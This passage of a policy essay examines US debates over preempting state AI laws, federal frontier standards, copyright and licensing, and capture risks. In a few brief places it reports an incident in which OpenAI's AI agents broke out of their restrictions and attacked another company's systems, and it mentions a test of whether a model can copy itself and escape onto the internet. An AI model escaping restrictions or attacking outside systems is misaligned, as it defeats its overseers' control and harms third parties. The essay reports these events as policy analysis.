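| 5 years | 82% | 50% | 29% |
| 10 years | 97% | 75% | 50% |

Someone who expects AI as soon as Amodei did should be almost certain that it would arrive during a ten-year moratorium, while states could not respond. The moratorium's supporters have a stronger case if they think AI will develop slowly, but then they can't also argue that the next two years will decide the race.

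The later years of a moratorium also do little to help win the race. If the median wait for transformative AI is two years, a ten-year moratorium would give companies an average of about 2.8 years of relief before it arrived, and the AI would exist for the other 7.2. A three-year moratorium would give them about 1.9 years of relief. Extending the moratorium from three years to ten therefore adds less than a year of relief that could affect who gets there first, and about six years in which the AI exists and states can't regulate it.

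Supporters of the moratorium might point out that Congress could have ended it early if AI became dangerous. But repeal would have needed both chambers and the president, or enough votes to override a veto, and the companies the moratorium protected would probably have lobbied to keep it. After a repeal, states would have needed time to write new laws.

Rapid progress can also make a state law obsolete. According to the Carnegie Endowment, critics of SB 1047 said its threshold for computing power could come to cover routine projects while missing smaller models with dangerous abilities. A legislature that passes a law based on one threshold may have to replace it within two years. But this is mainly an argument for laws that officials can update, and SB 53 already has a process for reviewing its definitions.

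The most serious answer is that a state's safety rules won't matter much if China reaches AGI first and gains permanent dominance. Someone who believes this should accept a long moratorium on state laws even if it only slightly improves America's chances. But the argument assumes that state laws would cause a delay large enough to matter. It also assumes that the first country's advantage would last, which is doubtful. And it leaves out the harm an American model could do, such as helping someone release a virus, which would be a disaster even if the United States had reached AGI first.

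### Whether a federal standard would fill the gap

Amodei did not object to every form of preemption. He proposed a federal law requiring frontier developers to publish how they test their models and reduce risks, and said it could then replace state laws. This avoids the main problem with the moratorium, provided that Congress passes the standard and the preemption together. The proposals since 2025 vary widely in what they would have put in place of state law:

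| Proposal | Length of preemption | Federal duties for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Ten years, later five | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | No fixed length | None, though it asked officials to recommend a federal standard |
| White House framework, March 2026 | No fixed length | A "minimally burdensome" standard for Congress to write |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Three years | Safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports, audits every six months |
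| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No end date in the summary | Similar reports, yearly audits, continuous outside assessment of the largest developers |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Unpublished | A duty to design AI to prevent catastrophes |
| Revised FRONTIER Act and SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | Stronger state laws survive | Federal minimum requirements |

Amodei's objection applies fully to the budget bill and the executive order, but much less to the bills of June and July 2026, which would have made most of the state frontier rules national and added more frequent outside checks. The June draft would also have let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules.

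Opinions on the two House bills differed even among people who wanted a federal standard. The Institute for Law & AI called the June draft the best attempt so far to design a federal framework for frontier AI, but thought Congress shouldn't pass it without narrowing the preemption and strengthening federal powers. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, called the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal to date. He liked that it would license independent organizations to assess each of the largest developers instead of writing technical standards into law, so that officials could adapt the assessments as AI changed.

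Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had protected whistleblowers, as California law does. Because the FRONTIER Act overrode state law only on transparency, audits and incident reports, California's protections might have survived, but employees in many other states would have had no similar protections.

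Timing is another weakness. The FRONTIER Act would have given officials 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and the June draft gave developers up to a year to hire their first independent auditor. If the median wait for transformative AI is two years, the chance of it arriving is about 16 percent in the first 180 days and 29 percent in the first year. If state duties ended when the president signed the law, there could be a dangerous gap before the federal duties began. Congress could easily avoid this by keeping each state requirement in force until its federal replacement took effect.

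A company trains a frontier model once and offers it everywhere, so California's rules affect people in Texas who never voted for them. This is the best argument for a national standard, and it doesn't depend on China or on a date for AGI. Frazier and Thierer object that a few states are imposing their will on the whole country, and the White House made a related point when it called AI development an interstate matter. A short timeline makes the argument somewhat more urgent. If powerful AI could cause a catastrophe anywhere in the country, people in Ohio need protection as much as people in California do, and they may not have time to wait for their own legislature.

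But all of this supports passing a good federal law, not removing state laws while Congress is still deciding what should replace them. Carson argued that over the past two decades states had protected families while Congress stalled. For example, California passed a broad privacy law in 2018, and Congress still hasn't passed one.

The November proposals deal with this risk by leaving stronger state laws in place, but companies would lose much of the uniformity they wanted, because they would still have to follow any state law that went further than the federal one. Lawyers would also argue about which laws are stronger. A 72-hour reporting deadline is clearly stricter than a 15-day one, but it is less obvious whether a yearly audit by a state agency protects people better than continuous assessment by a private firm.

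Congress could reduce the conflict by setting the federal minimum close to the strictest state law. It could combine the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois with California's 24-hour rule for emergencies and Illinois's independent audits. Few states would then have much reason to go further, so companies would mostly face one set of rules. Those rules would be stricter than what most states impose today, but that is a reasonable tradeoff if companies value uniformity as much as they say.

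## Light federal rules

If Congress overrode state AI laws, federal law alone would determine what an AI company has to do before it releases a model. In March 2025 OpenAI wanted federal law to require very little. Its requests amounted to forbearance, meaning the government chooses not to regulate something it could.

OpenAI proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership with federal experts. A company could refuse to have a model tested, and it could release a model without any agency's approval, even after a bad test result. OpenAI also wanted the government to defend its freedom to train on copyrighted works, so that neither regulators nor authors could delay the next model.

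Federal rules were already light. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests, but they didn't need permission to release a model. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

Companies check their own models before release. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told senators in May 2025 that Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that decided whether a model was safe to deploy (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). The disagreement is about whether anyone outside the company should be able to block a release.

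### The copyright argument

Fair use is an American legal doctrine that lets people use copyrighted works without permission in some circumstances. Courts consider, among other things, the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original. OpenAI argued that training qualifies because a model learns patterns from books and articles instead of reproducing them. Its warning that "the race for AI is effectively over" without fair use depends on four further claims:

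1. Chinese developers will train on copyrighted works whatever the law says.
2. Without fair use, American developers would lose access to those works.
3. More data makes better models.
4. The difference would be large enough to cost the United States its lead.

The claim about China is plausible. OpenAI wrote that China probably "already" had all the same data, so a ban on American training would hurt American companies without helping authors much. But this also weakens the last claim. If Chinese developers have the same data and are still about seven months behind, something other than data, such as computing power, must explain most of the American lead.

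The weakest claim is that American developers would lose access to copyrighted works without fair use, since they could often buy permission. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. If ten companies each paid that much every year, they would pay $15 billion a year in total, about 2 percent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026.

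Besides paying for licenses, a company that trains on much of the public internet would have to find millions of copyright owners, many of whom it could never identify. Small developers would have the most trouble negotiating licenses. Companies could also be liable for past training. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone willfully infringes, so 500,000 books could in theory cost $75 billion, which could ruin a company.

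Congress could deal with both problems by creating a license that lets AI companies train on copyrighted works if they pay the authors. Since 1909, American law has let musicians record songs that others have already released on similar terms. The race argument therefore supports access to copyrighted works, but not free access. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, told the May 2025 hearing that if AI companies don't pay people for their knowledge, the models might eventually stall for lack of new material.

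People can support treating AI training as fair use without believing in a short timeline. In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, Sag (2025) told the White House that a ruling against fair use would contradict precedent and sound policy, and that the government should be ready to act if courts ruled that way. TechSpot reported in March 2025 that at least one court already had. That June, two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta on whether training on books was fair use, though one judge stressed that other authors might win with better evidence.

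A short timeline makes the courts less of a threat. Authors sued Google over its book-scanning project in 2005, but Google kept scanning during the case and won in 2016. If transformative AI is two or three years away, a final ruling against fair use would probably come too late to affect who builds it. A judge could order a company to stop sooner, but that risk is much smaller than the one OpenAI described.

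### Altman's two answers

On May 16, 2023, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked three witnesses which AI rules they would introduce. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, OpenAI's Sam Altman first recommended a federal agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licenses of developers who broke the rules. He also wanted models to pass safety tests before release, including a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would audit the results.

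Altman had already agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that tools like his should need a license, adding, "We've been calling for this." But IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI.

He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for systems approaching AGI, which "may take a long time," and not for the models of the day. He suggested to Senator Jon Ossoff that the threshold could be an amount of computing power or, preferably, a dangerous ability such as helping to create new biological agents. Small companies, researchers and open-source developers would stay below it.

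On May 8, 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Sam Altman what would happen to America's chances in the AI race if it copied Europe and created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. Altman said it would be "disastrous." He argued that if rules kept American companies from building infrastructure, using competitive data or releasing the products people wanted, customers would go elsewhere. He said he didn't think the industry needed the government to set standards, though he said that could help. He asked for "one federal framework that is light touch."

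These answers are partly compatible. Licensing a few systems near AGI is much narrower than requiring approval for AI in general, and Altman told Schatz in 2025 that self-regulation was not enough. He compared AI to airplanes, which people board without testing them first. People can do so partly because the government certifies each design before it carries passengers. But a test that a model must pass before release is a form of prior approval, and Altman did not say he still wanted such a test for the most powerful systems.

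His AI timeline makes the change especially odd. In 2023 he wanted licensing as AGI approached, but he wasn't sure when that would be. In May 2025 he was confident that AGI would arrive before January 2029, which by his own earlier reasoning made the case for a license stronger.

Altman's explanation was that "as I've learned more about how the world works, I'm more afraid" of regulation going too far. He didn't say what he had learned. Other explanations are possible:

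The politics changed between Altman's Senate hearings in 2023 and 2025. In 2023 Democrats controlled the Senate, and senators from both parties liked the idea of licensing AI. By 2025 Republicans controlled it, and Cruz was questioning Altman. OpenAI had also announced its $500 billion Stargate project at the White House and needed officials' goodwill to build it. Altman largely agreed with his questioners in both hearings, although in 2023 he proposed a licensing agency to Kennedy without prompting.

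**Commercial interest.** OpenAI had the best model in 2023, and a licensing requirement would have burdened its challengers too. By 2025 it had stronger rivals and more than 500 million weekly users, so a delayed launch would have been costly. Altman pointed out at a 2023 hearing that he had no equity in OpenAI, but the company still had a stake in the rules. Eight days after the hearing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI law then under negotiation. He soon withdrew the threat, but it suggests that he had only ever supported some kinds of regulation.

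In 2023 Altman said the United States should go first on AI regulation but that "we do need something global," according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. In 2025, after DeepSeek had released R1, he told senators that the American lead over China was "not a huge amount of time." But he had been warning officials about a Chinese AGI project since 2017, so fear of China can't fully explain the change in his position.

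His position appears to have moved again in 2026. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk were at odds that September with President Trump, who was resisting calls for more government oversight. The same month, Altman said "we have needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security," according to Common Dreams.

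Politics can't easily explain this second change, because Trump was still president and still opposed. A more likely cause is an incident in July, when OpenAI's own AI agents broke out of their restrictions and attacked another company's systems. That could have changed Altman's mind or given OpenAI a reason to look responsible. Politics and commercial interest together seem the best explanation for 2025, but nobody outside the company can be sure. His motives also don't determine whether licensing is a good idea.

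### Why a near date can support either side

Rapid progress makes rules go out of date. If an agency took two years to write a rule, then at the pace METR has measured, models would be handling tasks about 100 times as long by the time it finished, and might be dangerous in ways nobody had considered.

Delay also leaves customers further behind when progress is fast. At the pace METR has measured, a three-month review would leave them with models that can handle tasks only about 56 percent as long as the newest models can. If task length doubled once a year instead, the figure would be 84 percent.

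But rapid progress also leaves less time to learn from mistakes. Governments have often written safety rules after accidents, such as plane crashes. Suppose companies release a new generation of models every six months, and regulators learn something useful from each one. Regulators will have 20 chances to learn if transformative AI is ten years away, but only four if it is two years away, so they will have to put more of their precautions in place beforehand.

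Whether light or strict rules are better depends mostly on whether people can undo the mistake. Congress can repeal a rule that becomes useless, though companies may have wasted money in the meantime. But if a company releases a downloadable model that can help someone make a biological weapon, nobody can recall every copy. This favors light rules for ordinary uses of AI and stricter ones for a few dangerous abilities, which is close to what Altman proposed in 2023.

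How much a government review would reduce an American lead also depends on what needs approval. Suppose the review takes three months and the lead is seven months. If a company needs approval only to release a model, it can train the next one during the review. Each release is then three months late, but the delays don't add up, so the lead in released products would shrink to four months at worst. If the company needs approval before each training run, and can't prepare the next run while it waits, it would be delayed by nine months over three generations and lose the whole lead.

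Requiring approval before release would therefore do little to slow a company's progress toward AGI, except by reducing its revenue and what it learns from customers. For the same reason, it would do little about dangers inside the company, such as the trouble OpenAI's agents caused during a test.

**Anthropic's request for testing.** In March 2025 Anthropic expected dramatic advances in AI over the next two to four years, especially in abilities relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. It had found "concerning improvements" in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about such weapons, even when the harmful intent was obvious.

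Anthropic asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, hire a team of experts, develop national security tests and give the testers access to classified computers. It wanted mandatory testing only if evidence showed critical risks, and argued that officials first needed the means to gather that evidence. This order is sensible if there is plenty of time. But if hiring the team, gathering the evidence and passing a law each took a year, and the median wait for transformative AI is two years, the law would have only about a 35 percent chance of coming first. Congress could save time by passing the law now, with a testing requirement that takes effect when officials find a serious risk.

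The government granted part of the request. It kept the institute under a new name and, in the AI Action Plan, directed it to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's Senate office, Casar said it had taken just four years to get from the first ChatGPT to models that nobody could properly control. The sponsors gave no date for superintelligence and based their case on the speed of progress and on incidents such as the one at OpenAI.

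Sanders had used an AI company's forecast more directly in March, to support a bill that would pause data center construction. The bill's findings, listed in *Section by Section* (2026), include Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs "in the next 1 to 5 years."

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, which many people would call AGI rather than superintelligence. The bill would permanently ban such systems, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti reported that it was unlikely to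 pass Congress.

The AI pause proposed by Sanders and Casar would probably last longer than the American lead over China. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and still had many rules to write. If a new AI department took as long, Chinese companies that kept working could catch up. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the American pause would begin without waiting for them. Sanders and Casar can reply that there is no point in being first to build something that nobody can control. The strength of that reply depends on whether developers can make such systems safe.

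Other lawmakers responded to the same events with a much less restrictive proposal. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reported that under the bill, a federal agency would publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely.

### Have rules slowed AI down?

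In 2025 Altman told senators that OpenAI staff had an "in joke" about announcing great new products that were "not available in the EU." He blamed a long process before a model could go out, and warned that Europeans could end up consistently months behind. Several well-known products did reach the European Union late:

| Product | United States | European Union | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
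| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months |

The table is fairly good evidence that European rules delay launches, because each row compares the same product in two places. But companies have other reasons to launch in stages, such as translation or a shortage of computing power, and they may hold a product back to put pressure on regulators.

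The delays had little to do with laws about AI. Ireland's privacy regulator raised concerns about Bard and Meta AI, and Apple blamed a European competition law. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, began in August 2025, after all four launches. They don't require a developer to get approval before releasing a model, so Cruz's description of Europe's approach was misleading. Launching a product late in Europe also doesn't mean that a company's research in California is slower.

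Sam Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI had spent "well over six months" testing and improving GPT-4 before release, and OpenAI still had the best model when GPT-4 came out. This example shows that a long review isn't necessarily disastrous, but it can't show that delay is always harmless. OpenAI had fewer strong rivals then, and the length of tasks AI can handle now more than triples in six months.

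Cruz told the 2025 hearing that only 6 percent of the world's funding for AI startups went to EU companies, and blamed regulation. The figure appears in a September 2024 report on European competitiveness that Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, wrote for the European Commission. The AI Act had entered into force only a month earlier, and companies didn't yet have to comply with any of it, so it can't have caused much of the gap. Draghi also blamed Europe's fragmented markets and shortage of risk capital.

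Studies of Europe's 2018 privacy law, the GDPR, give better evidence that regulation can reduce investment. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared technology startups in Europe and the United States and found that the European startups raised less money in fewer deals after the law took effect. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the law drove out about a third of them and that the number of new apps fell by half.

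These studies show that a broad law can do real damage to small companies, but they don't measure the effect of safety rules on a handful of very large ones. The comparison would also be hard to repeat for the AI Act's rules on frontier models, because they apply to American developers that sell in Europe as well as to European ones, which leaves no comparable group of developers exempt.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's strictest rules for lawful AI, which cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Companies were supposed to comply with most of these rules by August 2, 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported at the end of June that EU governments had given final approval to changes. Companies now have until December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for others, according to Mills'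 *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026).

Supporters of the changes said they would simplify the rules and protect Europe's competitiveness. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, agreed that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems were too demanding, but thought the changes were mostly cosmetic and had achieved only a delay. The duties for high-risk systems stayed the same. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, lawmakers did simplify some requirements for smaller organizations and add restrictions on sexual deepfakes.

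The postponement is evidence that European politicians thought the rules might be too costly, but not that the rules had slowed AI, because the postponed ones had not yet taken effect. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission estimated the costs at €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. Those costs could matter to a startup with ten employees, but they look modest for a company that spends billions on a model.

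The EU delayed its AI rules for uses such as hiring software but kept those for developers of the most powerful models. Its power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models still began in August 2026, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. Europe has therefore not abandoned AI regulation to keep up in a race to AGI.

METR's figures show no slowdown since the European duties for general-purpose AI models began in August 2025. That rules out a large effect on what the leading developers can build, but growth in computing power could easily hide a small one.

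China requires government approval before AI services are released to the public, so it is a test of the claim that such a rule would make the United States lose the AI race. Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, showed its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but couldn't open it to the general public until the government approved it at the end of August. By the end of 2024, officials had approved more than 300 AI services. Chinese models have nevertheless stayed only about seven months behind American ones.

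If requiring approval before release were disastrous for a country's AI industry, China's would probably be much further behind. Chinese companies might still have done even better without the approval rules, and American export controls make it harder to compare the two countries. Checking a chatbot for banned political content may also take less time than testing whether a model could help build a weapon.

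## Licensing and whether it protects the leading firms

China's approval rule shows that an AI industry can survive licensing, but licensing could still protect the few leading companies from newcomers. Critics have raised this objection since 2023, when OpenAI and others first cited the approach of very powerful AI as a reason for licensing.

### The safety case

Six days after Sam Altman recommended a licensing agency to the Senate, he and two of his co-founders explained why in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outdo experts in most fields and produce as much as one of today's largest corporations. They argued that such systems might threaten humanity's survival, so governments couldn't wait for an accident before acting. They wanted an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect,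 audit and restrict any project above a set level of ability or computing power. Projects below that level would need no license.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a license to release a model widely, which resembles drug approval, from a license to develop one. It says a development license might be necessary because thieves could steal a model before its release, and because a company could do harm by using a model internally. It compares this license to the special certificate that experimental aircraft need before test flights. The paper also says that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive, and it supports licensing only if evidence points to large-scale harm and other rules look inadequate.

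A short timeline makes the safety case for licensing more urgent, because it leaves little time to learn from accidents. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration only after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. But they warn that an agency would need new powers from Congress, and that federal rulemaking may be too slow to keep up with AI.

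Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar case in June 2026. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if current trends continued for "only a year or two longer." He wanted mandatory testing of frontier models, as with aircraft, by a government agency or government-authorized private organizations. The government could block or reverse the release of models that failed. He had previously supported only transparency laws, because nobody knew what form the risks would take. He said that had changed with Mythos, an Anthropic model that had proved alarmingly good at finding security flaws. Amodei could therefore point to an existing danger, while OpenAI in 2023 had relied almost entirely on a forecast.

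### Bootleggers and Baptists

The objection draws on a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler. Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit, although he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Firms can use political influence to obtain rules that keep new competitors out.

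Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained how such rules win public support. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he wrote that people often want the protection that regulation can provide, and gave the example of London's weavers, who got a rule about cloth into Magna Carta. His title refers to bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists made the public case for the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they sold illegal liquor and profited when the legal shops were closed.

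The investor Marc Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" account of regulation to AI in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his version, the Baptists were people who fear AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit from a government-protected cartel. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that October that some large companies were stoking fears of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Both had interests of their own, since Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups and Ng runs a fund that builds them.

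*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists several features of AI that make regulatory capture likely: rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the companies, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capture can happen without corruption. An official who wants to understand a frontier model may have almost nobody to ask except the people who built it.

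But capture theory shows only that regulation can go wrong in this way. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that political distortions are common but rejects the conclusion that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 even though most of the large carriers objected, which a strict version of Stigler's theory can't easily explain. Yandle's story also leaves open whether the Baptists were right, since a company may profit from a rule that the public needs.

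### What a license costs a small company

The simplest way a license favors incumbents is through fixed costs. Suppose, for illustration, that getting one costs every company $10 million. That is 1 percent of a $1 billion budget and 50 percent of a $20 million one. The larger company would barely notice, while the smaller one would probably give up or sell itself to a rival.

A licensing rule can spare small developers by applying only above a spending threshold. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). With that threshold, a company with $20 million would be exempt, and a $10 million license would cost any covered developer less than a tenth of what it spent on training.

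More recent proposals have set higher thresholds. Roll Call reported that the main duties in the Great American AI Act draft would have applied to developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published alongside Amodei's essay, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computational operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. For companies that large, $10 million is at most 2 percent of revenue or 1 percent of research spending.

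A startup that keeps growing still has to cross the threshold eventually. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls the audits and evaluations that OpenAI has proposed a "tollbooth" at the entrance to the frontier. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford a $10 million toll. A $100 million toll would take a fifth of that revenue, and some companies might stay small to avoid it.

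The larger problem is that dangerous models may get cheaper. If algorithms improve at the rate Leopold Aschenbrenner estimates, roughly threefold a year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $100 million in two years and $10 million in four. If the model is dangerous enough to need a license now, it will probably still be dangerous then. A fixed threshold would leave it unlicensed, while lowering the threshold to cover it would make the license cost as much as the training, which is worse than the 50 percent case.

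Anthropic partly concedes this, writing that the computing power needed for a dangerous model may fall and that a threshold based on a model's abilities may then make more sense. Such a threshold would protect the public better, though it would give small companies less protection. Anthropic's second condition also leaves a gap today, because a lab that spent $900 million a year and had little revenue would be exempt no matter how dangerous its model was.

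*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead proposes raising the threshold over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems, for which compliance would be a small part of the total cost. This spares newcomers, but it works only if people can defend themselves against last year's models by the time many companies can build them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns against a third response, governments preserving artificial bottlenecks on AI development to keep it easy to regulate. That would concentrate the industry and invite regulatory capture.

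Short timelines therefore weaken the fixed-cost objection. If transformative AI is two years away, a spending threshold has to work for only about two years, and few companies could afford to build one by then. If it is ten years away, the threshold will fail long before it arrives. Someone who supports licensing because of a short timeline should be willing to let the licensing requirement expire after a few years unless Congress renews it.

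### What other licenses have cost

Good estimates of what a frontier license would cost are hard to find. The most often quoted figures are for the cost of complying with the EU AI Act, which *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) puts at up to €400,000 for some systems and up to 17 percent of development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17 percent to a 2021 study by Moritz Laurer and others. That figure is a ceiling for a high-risk system whose developer had met none of the requirements beforehand, and it is weak evidence about the cost for frontier models. Even €400,000 is a little over 2 percent of a $20 million budget.

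Khan reports that the draft Great American AI Act implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. If the roughly five frontier developers paid for all of it, each would owe about $20 million a year, on top of the cost of its own staff and tests. That would be a small expense for any of them.

Licensing can cost much more when regulators demand exhaustive evidence. NuScale, an American company that designs small nuclear reactors, says it spent over $500 million and two million labor hours preparing to apply for approval of its first design. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission certified the design in January 2023, six years after NuScale applied. Some of the spending went to engineering that NuScale would have needed anyway, but a startup without a rich parent company could hardly have afforded to apply.

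Drug approval is probably the closest parallel, because a company can't sell a new drug until regulators accept it as safe and effective. Congress tightened the American rules in 1962. In 1990 the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found that regulation badly damaged research at smaller drug companies, while the largest gained more from weaker competition than they lost in research productivity. This is good evidence that approval rules can protect incumbents. The effect has not been permanent, since small biotechnology companies now discover many new drugs, though they often sell them to large companies that can pay for the trials.

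Europe's 2018 privacy law, the GDPR, had a milder effect. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that in the week after it took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer outside vendors for services such as advertising and analytics. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

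The GDPR applies to companies of almost every size, so it resembles a license without a threshold. But the study also suggests that websites may have kept Google because it seemed safer than an unknown supplier, and a threshold can't prevent that kind of preference. Hospitals and banks might similarly prefer an AI company with a federal license to an exempt startup.

### Delay

A review takes time as well as money, and incumbents can usually cover their expenses while they wait because they can keep selling their existing models while officials test the new one. A startup whose only product is under review still has to pay its staff but has nothing to sell.

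The voluntary review that President Trump announced in June 2026 lasts up to 30 days, about a quarter of METR's 3.6-month doubling time. That is long enough for the frontier to advance by roughly 21 percent on METR's measure. An earlier version of the plan would have allowed 90 days, long enough for an advance of about 77 percent. The shorter review is a modest burden for a company that releases a few major models a year, but it could be a serious one for a company that competes by improving its models every few weeks.

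If every leading company waited the same 30 days, their order would stay the same. The delay would mainly help competitors outside the system, but it would shorten the American lead over China in released models by only a month. A review would distort competition more if some companies got through faster than others, perhaps because they already knew the officials.

### Who writes the test

Incumbents can also gain by influencing the standard. Suppose officials decide that a safe model must have a particular kind of filter, which one company already uses. That company passes without extra work, while its rivals spend months rebuilding their products. A threshold doesn't protect rivals that are large enough to need a license too.

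Khan found several ways that OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI rules, published on June 2, 2026, would allow this kind of influence. OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop its methods with frontier developers and to use measurements that the developers supplied. One of the main measurements would be of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. There is no agreed way to measure this, so whoever designs the measure will largely decide what counts as dangerous. Independent auditors would check the companies every year, but the companies would hire and pay them.

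CAISI would also have to recruit from AI companies, since few other people have the right expertise, and some recruits would later go back. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues suggested rules for this, such as a waiting period before officials can work for a company they regulated. Khan's main suggestion is that the government could test the models itself. Certifying private assessors makes sense when there are too many products for officials to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers.

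This is a good suggestion, especially on a short timeline, because a network of private assessors would take years to build. The companies would keep some influence, since officials would still need their help to understand the models, but the government could publish its methods and keep the final say over them.

### The summer of 2026

Events in 2026 tested licensing, although Congress had passed no licensing law. In April Anthropic announced Mythos and let only a few dozen trusted organizations use it, because of its skill at finding security flaws. In early May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a government review of frontier models before release. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) warned that such a checkpoint would grow. It said that China had begun with a light registration rule, but officials later started withholding approval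 from models whose politics they disliked.

Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. He eventually signed an order that the lobbying firm BGR (2026) called a scaled-back version, though Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, described the two texts as nearly identical.

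On June 2, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order under which the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models," using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners." The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights pointed out in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) that a mandatory system would also need a government test for dangerous abilities.

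Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public days before, was a version of the same model with extra safeguards. According to HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to a frontier model. Anthropic had no way to tell which users were American, so it shut off both models for everyone.

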